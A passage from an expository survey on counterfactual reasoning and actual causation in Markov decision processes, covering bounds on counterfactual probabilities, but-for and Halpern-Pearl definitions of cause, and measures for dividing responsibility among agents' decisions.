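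Extra assumptions narrow the ranges. For the first patient, assuming stability reduced the gap to about 5 points, and assuming that better care never makes a patient's condition worse reduced it to about 1 point. Haugh and Singal warn that such bounds may be wrong if the assumption is false, so the narrower range needs support from medical knowledge.

Lally and colleagues also add two assumptions, stability and what they call counterfactual monotonicity. Under the second, an outcome that happened cannot become less likely in the counterfactual than its ordinary probability, and an outcome that could have happened but did not cannot become more likely. This rules out the shift from 0.6 to 0.65 in their three-state example. They tested the bounds on a frozen-lake task, an aircraft control task, Oberst and Sontag's sepsis simulator, and two versions of a grid that an agent has to cross. The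 table shows the average width of the bounds for a single transition and the worst-case value of the policies each method produced from 100 recorded runs.

| Environment | Width, no assumptions | Width, stability | Width, both assumptions | Worst case, policy from bounds | Worst case, policy from Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, more predictable | 0.100 | 0.098 | 0.082 | 346 | 304 |
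| Grid, less predictable | 0.646 | 0.638 | 0.552 | −81 | −230 |
| Sepsis | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.138 | 1,660 | −85 |
| Frozen lake | 0.359 | 0.353 | 0.307 | 37 | 3 |
| Aircraft | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.180 | −99 | −221 |

Lally and colleagues conclude from the widths of the bounds that their assumptions are not very restrictive. But the averages may understate the effect, because they leave out transitions with an upper bound of 0, and stability works by setting upper bounds to 0. The policies based on the bounds had better worst-case results in every environment, as one would expect, since they were designed for the worst case. The Gumbel-max policy sometimes had a higher average reward, for example in a sepsis run that ended in disaster. The comparison shows how much can go wrong if the Gumbel-max model is false. The formulas are also 4 to 251 times faster than sampling Gumbel noise.

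Neither assumption narrows the range for the late parcel if the labels include the corridor. When two actions have no next state in common, both assumptions hold automatically and exclude no models, so the range stays at 0 to 1. With the short labels, the assumptions give exactly 0. The engineer can narrow the 0-to-1 range only by finding out how obstacles get into corridors.

### Probabilities estimated from data

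So far the transition probabilities have been exact. In practice engineers estimate them from logs, which adds a second kind of uncertainty. Suppose the right corridor is blocked on only 5 per cent of trips and the left on 10 per cent. The right corridor then can't be blocked every time the left one is, so the lower bound for the late parcel rises to 0.5. But if engineers can estimate only that the left is blocked on 8 to 12 per cent of trips and the right on 3 to 7 per cent, the lower bound falls to about 0.13.

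*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) extends the bounds to this situation. The method calculates a confidence interval for every transition probability, then finds the lowest and highest counterfactual probability over all values in those intervals and all compatible causal models. If the intervals contain the true probabilities with 90 per cent confidence, the counterfactual bounds hold with at least that confidence. The analyst has to know in advance which transitions are possible.

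They tested the method on the more predictable grid by estimating how much reward an improved policy would have earned in runs recorded under a poor one. The true average reward was 333.

| Source of the transition probabilities | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simulated runs | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 simulated runs | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 simulated runs | 241 | 389 |
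| Exact probabilities | 249 | 387 |

Going from 10,000 runs to a million narrows the range from 215 to 148. Knowing the probabilities exactly would narrow it only to 138. Almost all the uncertainty left after a million runs is therefore about the causal mechanism, and more runs of the same kind cannot reduce that uncertainty.

Even when it allowed for uncertain probabilities, the Gumbel-max model produced worse policies than the new bounds did. Across all models compatible with the true probabilities, its policies had an average worst-case value of 227 on this grid, against 283 for the new bounds. On the frozen lake, the values were −5 and 35. The model also often underestimated how many of the agent's actions would have had to change to reach a given reward. The new upper bounds are exact. The lower bounds are looser than necessary in one class of cases, but using exact ones takes longer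 and altered at most 4.4 per cent of transitions.

Even these bounds assume that the states include everything that matters. When they don't, a worse policy can look better, as it did in an experiment by Oberst and Sontag. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis under a good treatment policy, hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status, and learned an MDP from the remaining data. A new policy derived from this MDP looked better than the original in both standard evaluations and Gumbel-max counterfactuals, but it was actually much worse. The counterfactuals were still useful because they identified patients to check. In about 10 per cent of runs, the patient had died but the model predicted survival under the new policy. The chart of one such patient showed that the new policy would have stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low.

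### When the recorded run stops mattering

Changing an early action can take an agent to states far from the recorded run. Kazemi and colleagues point out that a Gumbel-max counterfactual may then become an ordinary forecast. This happens once the alternative path reaches a state and action that share no possible next state with the recorded step at that time, because the record then has no effect on the probabilities. For example, the robot's 0.9 under the longer labels is the Q-value of going right, which the engineer could have calculated without reading the log.

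The solution is to consider only alternative paths that stay within reach of the recorded one. From each point on an alternative path, it must be possible to reach, within k steps, a state and action that share a possible next state with the state and action recorded at that time. A larger k allows the path to differ more from what happened.

In one test, an agent crossing a four-by-four grid fell into a dangerous square at time 3. With k at 6 or less, every permitted path also led there, so changing its actions did not improve the result. With k at 7 or more, the agent could reach the goal. In a simulated epidemic, the recorded policy did nothing for seven steps while an infection spread from one person through a population of ten. Without the restriction, the best alternative was to vaccinate the infected person at once, which ended the epidemic. With a moderate k, the best permitted policy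 still reduced infections substantially. In sepsis runs that ended in death, alternatives did better only when k was large, because the first few treatments largely determine what follows. For a patient who was still ill at the end, k = 3 was enough to find the best policy.

The restriction makes explanations more specific to the run, but it can exclude the most useful one, such as vaccinating the first patient. Even with the restriction, when k = 7 a path may go several steps without any influence from the record, and for those steps the result is still a forecast. The Gumbel-max model uses the ordinary probability for such steps, whereas the bounds allow for every way the recorded noise might have been connected to the noise on the alternative path. For a rare event such as the robot's obstacle, the range can be as wide as 0 to 1.

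## Testing whether a decision was an actual cause

Suppose a camera shows that the right-hand corridor was clear during the late delivery. The engineer then knows how the delivery would have ended under each of the robot's other choices, and can ask which choice caused the delay. An actual cause is a cause of a particular event in a particular run. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several formal definitions of actual cause, which give the same answer in easy cases like this one but not in harder ones.

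### The but-for test

The simplest definition is the but-for test lawyers use, which says that a decision caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Triantafyllou and colleagues define this for sets of decisions, where a set D is a but-for cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions.

1. The agent made the decisions in D, and the outcome happened.
2. There are alternatives to those decisions under which, with the same noise, the outcome would not have happened.
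3. No smaller set taken from D is enough.

In symbols, condition 2 is (M, u) ⊨ [D ← d′] ¬φ, where M is the structural causal model, u is the run's noise, and ¬φ means that the outcome φ does not happen. The intervention [D ← d′] replaces the decisions in D with the alternatives d′. Decisions outside D still follow the agent's policy, so they may change in response.

In the late delivery example, going left passes the test because the parcel would have been on time if the robot had gone right. Charging fails because the robot would have met the same obstacle without charging. Waiting fails because the parcel would also have been late if the robot had turned back. Going left and waiting together meet condition 2 but not condition 3, since changing the corridor alone would have been enough to avoid the delay. The choice of corridor is therefore the only cause among the robot's decisions.

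If the camera had shown an obstacle on the right as well, no change to the robot's decisions would have helped, and none of them would be a cause. Without a camera, the engineer can give only the probability that going left was a cause, and that probability depends on how obstacles arise.

### Overdetermination and backups

On another day the robot skips charging and goes left. Its battery is too weak for the trip, the left corridor has an obstacle, and the right one is clear. If the robot had changed only one decision, it would still have been delayed, either by the obstacle or by the weak battery. Neither decision is therefore a but-for cause by itself, although changing both would have prevented the delay. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Triantafyllou and colleagues apply the test to sets of decisions, so under their version the two decisions together count as a cause.

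Suppose the robot's battery ran flat before it reached the obstacle, which would otherwise have stopped it later. Under the but-for test, the cause is still the pair of decisions, but most people would say that skipping the charge made the parcel late and that the choice of corridor had nothing to do with it. Philosophers call this preemption. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Her throw fails the but-for test because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if she had not thrown.

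Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, argue that failures in groups of machines and software agents routinely follow these patterns, and that methods that name a single culprit misrepresent such failures. They add a third pattern, omission, in which a supervisor never sends a command to halt. Their auditing system gives each required but missing command its own variable, so it can test omissions the same way it tests actions.

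### The modified Halpern-Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition in 2001 to deal with such cases and revised it in 2005. Halpern's 2015 version, which he calls the modified definition, is simpler. A set of events X, which may be decisions, is an actual cause of an outcome φ if:

- **AC1.** X and φ both happened.
- **AC2.** There is a set W of other variables, and there are alternatives x′ to X, such that φ would not have happened if X had been x′ while every variable in W kept the value it actually had.
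- **AC3.** No smaller set taken from X meets AC1 and AC2.

In symbols, AC2 is (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ, where W is the contingency, the set of variables held at the values w they had in the recorded run. If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for condition, so any single decision that passes the but-for test also passes this one. AC3 excludes irrelevant additions to a cause. Without it, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire.

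To apply the definition to the robot with the flat battery, the engineer needs variables that record what stopped it. The robot "ran flat" if it had not charged and its battery was too weak. It "stopped at the obstacle" if there was an obstacle in its corridor and it had not already run flat. It was late if either happened. In the recorded run, "ran flat" was true and "stopped at the obstacle" was false.

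If the robot had charged, it would not have run flat, and if the engineer holds "stopped at the obstacle" at its actual value of false, the parcel arrives on time. Skipping the charge is therefore a cause by itself. Suzy's throw is a cause for the same reason. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, and if that is held fixed, the bottle survives when Suzy doesn't throw. Going left is not a cause, because the robot would still have run flat if it had gone right, whichever variables the engineer holds at their actual values.

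This repair works only if the model includes the two variables for what stopped the robot. Without them, the definition returns the pair of decisions, just as the but-for test does. Triantafyllou and colleagues restrict contingencies to decisions. Their version can repair cases in which the backup is another decision, but it could not repair this one, because the thing to hold fixed is an event in the corridor.

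The outcome is overdetermined if nothing in the model distinguishes the weak battery from the obstacle. In that case, skipping the charge and going left are together a cause, and each is what Halpern calls part of a cause. He illustrates the distinction with two companies that dump 100 kg and 60 kg of pollutant into a river and kill the fish.

| Amount that kills the fish | Causes under the modified definition |
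|---|---|
| 120 kg | Each company's dumping |
| 80 kg | The 100 kg only |
| 50 kg | Both together, neither alone |

Halpern sees it as an advantage that the definition distinguishes the top row, where it took both companies to kill the fish, from the bottom row, where either was enough. In everyday speech, people would often call each company a cause in both rows. An analyst who reports only single-decision causes will miss everything in the bottom row, so a report should also list the parts of causes.

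The 2001 and 2005 versions let the analyst set other variables to values they never had. This makes each company a cause when 50 kg is enough, but it also counts some things as causes that seem wrong. For example, if candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, the older versions count none of B's voters as a cause of A's victory. But if there is also a third candidate who receives no votes, B's two voters become causes, because the analyst may imagine eight of A's voters switching to the third candidate. The modified definition does not allow this, since nobody switched. It is also stricter in general, because every part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both older versions.

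### When decisions react to other decisions

An agent's later decisions depend on what it sees, whereas an obstacle stays where it is whatever the robot does. Triantafyllou and colleagues use two examples to show that this dependence can make both definitions fail.

In one example, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and uses the second only if the water is still clean. The assassin poisons the water at the first chance and leaves it alone at the second. Under the but-for test, the cause is these two decisions taken together, because without the first poisoning the assassin would have used the second chance. This is odd because saving the victim requires the assassin to leave the water alone at the second chance, as the assassin actually did. The decision that has to change is the second poisoning, which would have occurred only in the counterfactual. The modified Halpern-Pearl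 definition holds the second decision at its actual value, so the first poisoning is a cause by itself.

In the other example, a bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine. The assassin watches and puts poison in whichever drink has no antidote. The antidote works only if it is in the same drink as the poison. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies.

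Under the but-for test, the assassin's decision was a cause, because poison in the water would have done no harm. The bodyguard's decision was not, because if the antidote had gone into the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water and the victim would still have died. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, each decision was a separate cause. The bodyguard's counts because the victim lives if the analyst holds the poison fixed in the wine and moves the antidote there. Triantafyllou and colleagues find this counterintuitive, since the bodyguard had no control over the outcome.

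Their own definition uses each agent's information state, which is everything the agent bases its choice on at a given moment. To divide a but-for cause in two, the analyst compares what each agent knew at each decision in the recorded run with what it would have known in the counterfactual. Decisions made with the same information in both form the actual cause, and the others form the contingency.

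In the poisoner example, the but-for cause contains both decisions. At the first chance, the assassin knows the same things in both worlds, so that decision is the cause. At the second chance, the water is poisoned in one world and clean in the other, so that decision becomes part of the contingency. In the bodyguard example, the but-for cause contains only the assassin's decision, not the bodyguard's, and the assassin would have seen the antidote in the water in both worlds.

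| Example | But-for test | Modified Halpern-Pearl | Triantafyllou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoner | Poisoning the water, together with later leaving it alone | Poisoning the water | Poisoning the water |
| Bodyguard | Poison in the wine | Poison in the wine; separately, antidote in the water | Poison in the wine |

They turn the two examples into general conditions. Under *counterfactual eligibility*, a decision can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the counterfactual. The but-for test violates this condition in the poisoner example. Under *actual cause-witness minimality*, a cause and its contingency together cannot contain a smaller cause and contingency. The Halpern-Pearl definition violates this condition in the bodyguard example, because it counts the antidote as a cause with the poison held fixed, even though the poison is a cause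 without any contingency.

In *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, Liu and Belle (2025) remove an opening stretch of a recorded action sequence, then delete any later action that has become impossible and keep the rest. If the removed stretch includes a robot picking up an object, for example, the later drop is deleted too. Under this rule, the poisoner would still leave the water alone at the second chance, because that remains possible, whatever its policy would choose. The rule is easy to apply to a log because it needs no model of the policy, but it leaves out every reaction except those forced by physics or the rules of the system.

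### Disputed verdicts and appeals to normality

These verdicts rest on intuitions, and people's intuitions differ. Halpern admits he knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition is the right one, and says the best one can do is show that it is useful. *Actual Causality*, a BSPS review of Halpern's book on the subject, also warns that causal judgements can vary with how someone describes the events and may be mixed up with moral judgements.

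There is a reasonable case for calling the bodyguard's decision a cause. The victim died because the antidote and the poison were in different drinks, and the bodyguard's choice partly determined that. Calling the decision a cause need not mean blaming the bodyguard, since blame also depends on what an agent knew. Both this verdict and the popular answer about the poisoner come from holding a later decision at its actual value, even though the agent would have chosen differently. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that the Halpern-Pearl definition would find no cause in the poisoner example if it could hold fixed only decisions whose information was unchanged.

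Du and Chen describe a scheme that gives another reason to separate causation from blame. A malicious agent adopts a policy of sending a harmful command whenever it receives a certain message from an innocent agent, and behaving well otherwise. The innocent agent's message is then a but-for cause of the harm. It is also a cause under the definition of Triantafyllou and colleagues, since the innocent agent would have had the same information either way, so accounting for how policies react does not clear that agent. Du and Chen's system therefore records the agent as causally involved but treats it as culpable only if it also broke one of its own duties.

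Some defenders of the Halpern-Pearl approach rank situations by how normal they are. Halpern (2008) introduced normality in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* to repair what he called a serious defect in the earlier definition. The 2015 paper applies it to a different bodyguard, who puts an antidote in a victim's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The victim survives. Under the modified definition, the antidote is a cause of survival, because the victim would have died if the poison had been held in place and the antidote removed. But a world with the poison and no antidote is less normal than the actual one, since it contradicts the story about when the assassin adds poison. If the analyst excludes less normal worlds, the antidote is no longer a cause.

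This does not fix the definition in the water-and-wine example. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that, given the assassin's aims, any world with the poison and antidote in the same drink is abnormal. The victim survives only in those worlds. If they are excluded, the bodyguard no longer counts as a cause, but neither does the assassin, which is worse than the original answer. Ranking the worlds by how well they fit the assassin's policy would not help either, because moving the antidote into the poisoned drink departs from that policy as much as moving the poison into the drink with the antidote.

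Excluding abnormal worlds can also rule out a correct verdict. The flat-battery verdict depends on a world in which a charged robot drives down an obstructed corridor without stopping, and a strict analyst might exclude that world too. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), by Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, treats such disagreement as something a theory should explain. People can agree on the causal structure of a case and still name different causes because they rank normality differently. The ranking is therefore another input, and an engineer has to state it along with the result.

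Another defence is to change the model. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (Halpern, 2014) shows that several supposed counterexamples fit two stories that prompt different intuitions, and that extra variables can tell the stories apart. The variables for what stopped the robot did this. But an analyst who adds variables after seeing the verdict can sometimes choose the verdict, so it is safer to settle the model before running the test.

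### How often the definitions go wrong in a card game

Triantafyllou and colleagues checked how often their two conditions fail outside invented stories, using a team version of the bidding game Goofspiel. Two teams of two players compete, and each player holds cards numbered 1 to N. In each round, the players see a prize card and simultaneously play one card each. The team with the higher total wins points equal to the prize, and the team with more points after N rounds wins.

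The researchers treated one team as the agents to be investigated and gave both members simple fixed rules. One member, for example, matched the prize card whenever it could. The opponents played partly at random. For each N from 4 to 8, they took 50 games that the agents had failed to win, 250 in all, and searched the agents' alternative plays for every cause of that failure. They used the Gumbel-max model for the counterfactuals and ignored any cause that, together with its contingency, involved more than four decisions.

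In one five-card game, the prizes came up in the order 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, all four players matched them, and the game ended in a 0–0 draw. The first agent's opening 5 was by itself a cause of the draw, because its team would have won by a point if it had played a 1 or a 2. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, the search also found a cause made up of three plays, including the same agent's 4 in round two and its 3 in round three. But if the agent had played its 1 in round two, it would have gone into round three holding 2, 3 and 4 instead of 1, 2 and 3. Its round-three play would then have been a response to a different hand, which violates the eligibility condition. The paper's own definition moves that play into the contingency.

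In the six-card game, the two agents make 12 decisions. In at least half of those games, the but-for test counted three or more of the 12 as parts of causes in violation of the eligibility condition, and the Halpern-Pearl definition did so for two or more. The but-for test never violates the minimality condition, because it uses no contingencies. The Halpern-Pearl definition violated it for at least four causes in most of the games, out of a total that was usually 13 or more. Many of these violations came from contingencies that included more decisions than necessary. Requiring the smallest possible contingency reduced the violations considerably but did not eliminate them.

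These figures show that reacting policies often matter, at least when each play changes the hand a player chooses from next. They do not show that the other definitions are wrong as often, because the researchers wrote both conditions to express their own intuitions and then designed a definition to satisfy those conditions. The researchers also assumed full knowledge of the policies and the noise, which an investigator rarely has.

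### Causes in random systems

The definitions so far give a yes-or-no answer when the noise is known. When it is not, an analyst can calculate the probability of a "yes", as with the late parcel, or use a definition stated in terms of probabilities.

*HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating groups of AI agents, adapts the Halpern-Pearl definition to replays. The investigator removes one agent's action, holds selected other agents to their original actions, and reruns the system many times. The action counts as a cause if removing it reduces the frequency of the harm by more than a threshold the investigator has declared, even at the lower end of a 95 per cent confidence interval. The investigator also measures the effect with all the other agents free to compensate, and reports both results.

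A different tradition starts from the idea that causes raise the probability of their effects. Baier, Funke and colleagues (2022), in *On probability-raising causality in Markov decision processes*, define a set of states as a cause if, under every policy that can reach it,

Pr(effect | the run reaches the set) > Pr(effect).

The strict version requires each state in the set to satisfy the inequality, while the global version requires this only of the set as a whole. In one of their examples, the effect has probability 1/2 overall, 1 after state c₁ and 1/4 after state c₂. State c₁ is a cause by itself. The two states together are a global cause because the effect has probability 5/8 after either is reached, even though c₂ alone lowers it to 1/4. The global version is useful when a monitor can't tell certain states apart, or when the question is which agent's states matter as a group. *Foundations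 of probability-raising causality in Markov decision processes* (Baier, Piribauer and Ziemek, 2022) extends the approach from states to patterns in the path a run takes.

For the courier robot, meeting an obstacle is a cause of lateness in this sense, because it makes lateness certain, while the probability of lateness is at most 0.82 under any policy. Surprisingly, skipping the charge is not a cause. The definition requires a cause to raise the probability of lateness under every policy, but a robot that always skips charging is late with probability 0.82 both overall and after skipping. Choosing the left corridor is not a cause either, because the corridors are equally risky.

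Baier and colleagues also measure how well a cause accounts for the effect. Their recall measure is the probability that a run that reached the effect had passed through the cause first. For the obstacle, recall is 1 if the robot always charges but at most 0.12 if it never does, since most of those deliveries fail because of the battery. All this describes the building and the robot in general, so it can help an engineer decide which states to avoid but not find out what made a particular parcel late.

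*Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) also works at the general level. It defines a cause as a smallest set of facts about the state that guarantees a given effect, and uses such causes to shrink large models by merging similar states.

The philosopher Luke Fenton-Glynn combined probability-raising with the Halpern-Pearl approach. Roughly, the effect must be more probable with the cause than without it, when the contingencies are the same in both cases. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour, 2025) presents an automatic search for such causes. The search takes a Markov chain as input, which is an MDP with a fixed policy, so the next state depends only on the current state and chance.

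They explain the search with Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car in a valley has to build up enough speed to reach a hilltop. From the start, noise sends the car to one of two states with equal probability. In one, it is at position 0.3, moving slowly and accelerating. The probability of passing through that state and then failing is 0.345, while the probability of failing without passing through it is 0.15, so the search returns that state as the cause. Each figure includes the 0.5 chance of taking its branch, so the failure rates after the two states are 0.69 and 0.3. The comparison is fair here because the branches are equally likely. If they weren't, the search could pick a state merely because the car reaches it often.

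The researchers ran the search on models of Mountain Car, Lunar Lander (a simulated spacecraft landing) and an F-16 autopilot simulator, after adding artificial noise to all three. A direct search gives the whole problem to a constraint solver. Their faster method groups similar states to make a smaller model, looks for a cause there, and splits a group if it finds none. Any cause it finds is also a cause in the full model. The table gives the search times for the largest model of each system, with the faster method using the better of two rules for splitting groups.

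| System | States | Direct search | With grouped states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 27,547 | 18 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| Lunar Lander | 47,915 | 39 seconds | 9.9 seconds |
| F-16, reaching a set speed | 13,842 | 9,582 seconds | 396 seconds |
| F-16, reaching a set altitude | 6,535 | 7,464 seconds | 320 seconds |

The F-16 models were the slowest to search, although they had the fewest states. Their runs are longer and branch less, and long runs are harder to search. An agent's trajectory with many steps is likely to be hard to search for the same reason.

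In one F-16 run, the aircraft had to climb from 1,000 to about 1,400 feet, and failed by exceeding a G-force limit. The search identified a state at 1,293 feet from which failure was certain. In the counterfactual, turbulence led instead to one of three other states, with failure probabilities of 0.19, 0 and 0. The researchers explain that the aircraft had climbed quickly, which prompted a sharp elevator correction. This can't be the whole explanation, because the aircraft was even higher, at 1,349 feet, in one of the safe states.

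The search returns states as causes, and both noise and the controller helped bring those states about. An engineer who wants to know which of the autopilot's decisions to change still has to test the decisions that led to them. The researchers leave to future work models with open choices of action and models in which the agent sees only part of the state.

### The cost of exact tests

Testing whether one decision is a but-for cause takes one counterfactual run for each alternative. The Halpern-Pearl test takes far more, because the analyst must also consider which other variables to hold fixed. In the median coding session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recorded, the agent took 59 actions. When testing one of them, an analyst could hold fixed any subset of the other 58, which gives about 3 × 10¹⁷ contingencies. If a cause can include several actions, each action can be changed, held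 fixed or left free, which raises the number of combinations to about 10²⁸, even with a single alternative per action.

Halpern proved that deciding whether a single event is a cause under the modified definition is NP-complete. A proposed contingency is easy to check, but no known method finds one in polynomial time in every case, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Causes with several members are somewhat harder to test because the analyst must also show that no smaller set would do. The older definitions are harder still in general models, as *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and Halpern, 2014) showed for the 2005 version. The modified definition is easier because the analyst chooses which variables to hold fixed but not their values.

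These results describe the worst case, and checking causes is much easier in some kinds of model. A fault tree shows how component failures combine, through "and" and "or" gates, to make a system fail. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) proves that checking a cause in such a tree takes polynomial time under the modified definition, though it is still NP-complete under both older ones. For Baier and colleagues' probability-raising causes, checking the strict version also takes polynomial time, but their method for checking the global version may take much longer.

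Engineers can also give the search to a SAT solver, software built for hard logical problems, as *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving* (2019) does for the Halpern-Pearl definition. According to *Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025), such exact methods work only when every variable has two values and the analyst knows all the equations. The paper's own method has neither restriction and can handle random systems. It requires a way to test any proposed change, such as a simulator, and a score for how close a change comes to preventing the outcome. Someone must design this score for each new problem. At each stage, the method extends only the most promising combinations of changes, so it runs in polynomial time but may miss causes.

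A simpler way to reduce the work is to restrict what is tested. Du and Chen first discard commands whose effects never reached the outcome, then search the rest exhaustively and confirm each cause by replay. *HANSARD* tests whole agents instead of single actions, which leaves few combinations, so most of its work is repeating the runs. Triantafyllou and colleagues' limit of four decisions would cut the 10²⁸ combinations for the coding session to about 7 million. A fast simulator could run that many, but rerunning a language-model agent 7 million times would be impractical.

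## Dividing responsibility among several decisions

A test for actual causes often finds more than one. In the five-card game that ended in a 0–0 draw, Triantafyllou and colleagues found nine causes, or 19 if each combination of cause, alternative play and contingency is counted separately. Anyone who has to fix the agents or divide the cost of the damage needs to know how much each decision contributed. Researchers have proposed several measures of this, which can give different numbers for the same causes.

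### Degree of responsibility

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) compares two elections. In a 6–5 win, each of the six supporters could have changed the result by voting the other way, but in an 11–0 win no supporter could have done so alone. Each of the eleven is still a cause under the 2001 Halpern-Pearl definition, because the analyst may suppose that other people voted differently. However, each seems less responsible than a supporter in the close election.

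They therefore define a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that cause. Anything that is not a cause has degree 0. In the 6–5 election, N is 0, so each supporter has degree 1. In the 11–0 election, five other supporters have to switch before one more vote would change the result, so each has degree 1/6. In a 1,001–0 election, each has degree 1/501.

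On the day the courier robot skipped charging and went left, its battery was too weak for the trip and the left corridor had an obstacle. Changing either decision would have changed the result only if the other had also been changed, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. In the late delivery with a clear right-hand corridor, going left has degree 1 and the robot's other decisions have degree 0.

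A backup lowers a cause's degree of responsibility even if the backup never has any effect. Suzy's throw is the only cause of the broken bottle, but its degree is 1/2, because whether the bottle breaks depends on her throw only if Billy does not throw.

Chockler and Halpern define blame as the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected before acting, given what it believed. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the other nine have 0, while each of the ten has degree of blame 1/10. For the charged courier robot, going left causes a delay only if the left corridor has an obstacle and the right one is clear. If obstacles arise independently, the robot's blame for going left is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and its blame for going right would have been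 the same.

### An agent that would have repeated its mistake

The same idea can measure the responsibility of a whole agent. For each cause, the analyst divides the number of the agent's decisions in the cause by the total number of decisions in the cause and its contingency. The agent's degree of responsibility is the largest of these fractions.

Triantafyllou and colleagues show that when an agent acts more than once, this has the strange result of making a more persistent agent less responsible. In the poisoner example, the contingency includes leaving the water alone at the second chance, so the assassin's degree is 1/2. An assassin who would never have used the second chance has degree 1, because the first poisoning is then a cause without any contingency. With ten chances, the persistent assassin's degree would fall to 1/10. A designer could therefore reduce an agent's measured responsibility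 by making it repeat its mistakes.

Their 2022 family of measures removes this effect by leaving the agent's own decisions out of the count for the contingency. It also averages over causes instead of taking the largest fraction. The degree of an agent is

Σ b_c (m_c / k_c) / Σ b_c,

where each c is one combination of a cause, alternative actions and a contingency. Here m_c is the number of the agent's decisions in the cause, and k_c is the number of decisions in the cause and contingency together, minus the agent's own decisions in the contingency. The weights b_c determine which combinations count and how much. Both assassins now have degree 1.

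The choice of weights matters a great deal. In the five-card game, the 19 combinations give these degrees for the two agents on the team that failed to win:

| What the measure counts | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Only the largest fraction (Chockler-Halpern) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Each cause once | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Each cause once for every set of alternative plays | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Every combination, including contingencies | 0.32 | 0.61 |
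| Every combination, weighted by the improvement in score | 0.29 | 0.66 |

The Chockler-Halpern measure assigns less responsibility to the second agent because the first agent's opening 5 was a cause by itself, while the second agent's opening 5 was a cause only under a contingency. But the second agent had more alternative openings that could have helped its team win (1, 2 or 3) than the first agent did (1 or 2). The second agent's opening play appears in eight combinations with a contingency, and in seven of them the contingency is one of that agent's own later plays, which the new measures ignore. The more of these combinations a measure counts, the larger the share of responsibility it assigns to the second agent.

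Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that the number of causes an agent takes part in is evidence of its power over the outcome. This is reasonable in a card game, where the rules fix the list of possible plays, but less convincing for a language-model agent. If an analyst lists "refuse politely" and "refuse curtly" as separate alternatives to paying a refund, a measure that counts alternatives will assign more responsibility to the agent that paid the refund, although nothing about the case has changed.

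The new measures also protect only against an agent's own repeated mistakes. Suppose one assassin poisons the water, and a second would have done so if the first had not. The second assassin's decision to leave the water alone is part of the contingency, so the first has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and the second has 0. Two agents that back each other up can therefore still reduce their total responsibility.

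### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides what a group achieves among its members. An analyst can apply it to the steps of a run, and the resulting shares always add up to the total effect.

Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and in a recorded run, both did. If the agent chose again at either step, it would make the error with probability 0.3, independently of the other step. Shah defines v(S) as the probability of failure when the steps in the set S keep their recorded actions and the agent chooses again at the others.

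| Steps that keep their recorded actions | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| One of the two | 0.3 |
| Both | 1 |

The recorded actions raised the probability of failure from 0.09 to 1, a total effect of 0.91. Redrawing either step while keeping the other reduces the probability from 1 to 0.3, so each step has an effect of 0.7. The two effects add up to 1.4, which is more than the total effect.

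The Shapley value avoids this double counting by restoring the recorded actions one at a time and averaging each action's effect over the possible orders. If the analyst restores step 1 first, the probability of failure rises from 0.09 to 0.3, an increase of 0.21. If step 1 comes second, the probability rises from 0.3 to 1, an increase of 0.7. Step 1's share is the average, (0.21 + 0.7)/2 = 0.455. Step 2 gets the same share by the same calculation, and the two shares add up to 0.91.

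For n steps, the share of step i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S of the other steps. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the steps in S come before step i. A theorem that H. P. Young published in 1985 shows that no other rule has all of the following properties: the shares add up to the total, steps that contribute nothing get 0, steps that contribute equally get equal shares, and a step's share depends only on what it adds and never falls when it adds more.

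These properties do not determine what should replace a recorded action. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) considers replacing it with a random action, an action from a fixed reference policy or, as in the example, a new action sampled from the agent's own policy.

The last option has a weakness similar to that of the Chockler-Halpern measure. If the agent in the example made each error nine times in ten, the probability of failure would be 0.81 with both steps redrawn and 0.9 with one redrawn. Each step's share would be only (0.09 + 0.1)/2 = 0.095. A less reliable agent therefore gets smaller shares for the same two errors. A fixed reference policy prevents this because the comparison doesn't depend on the agent's own habits.

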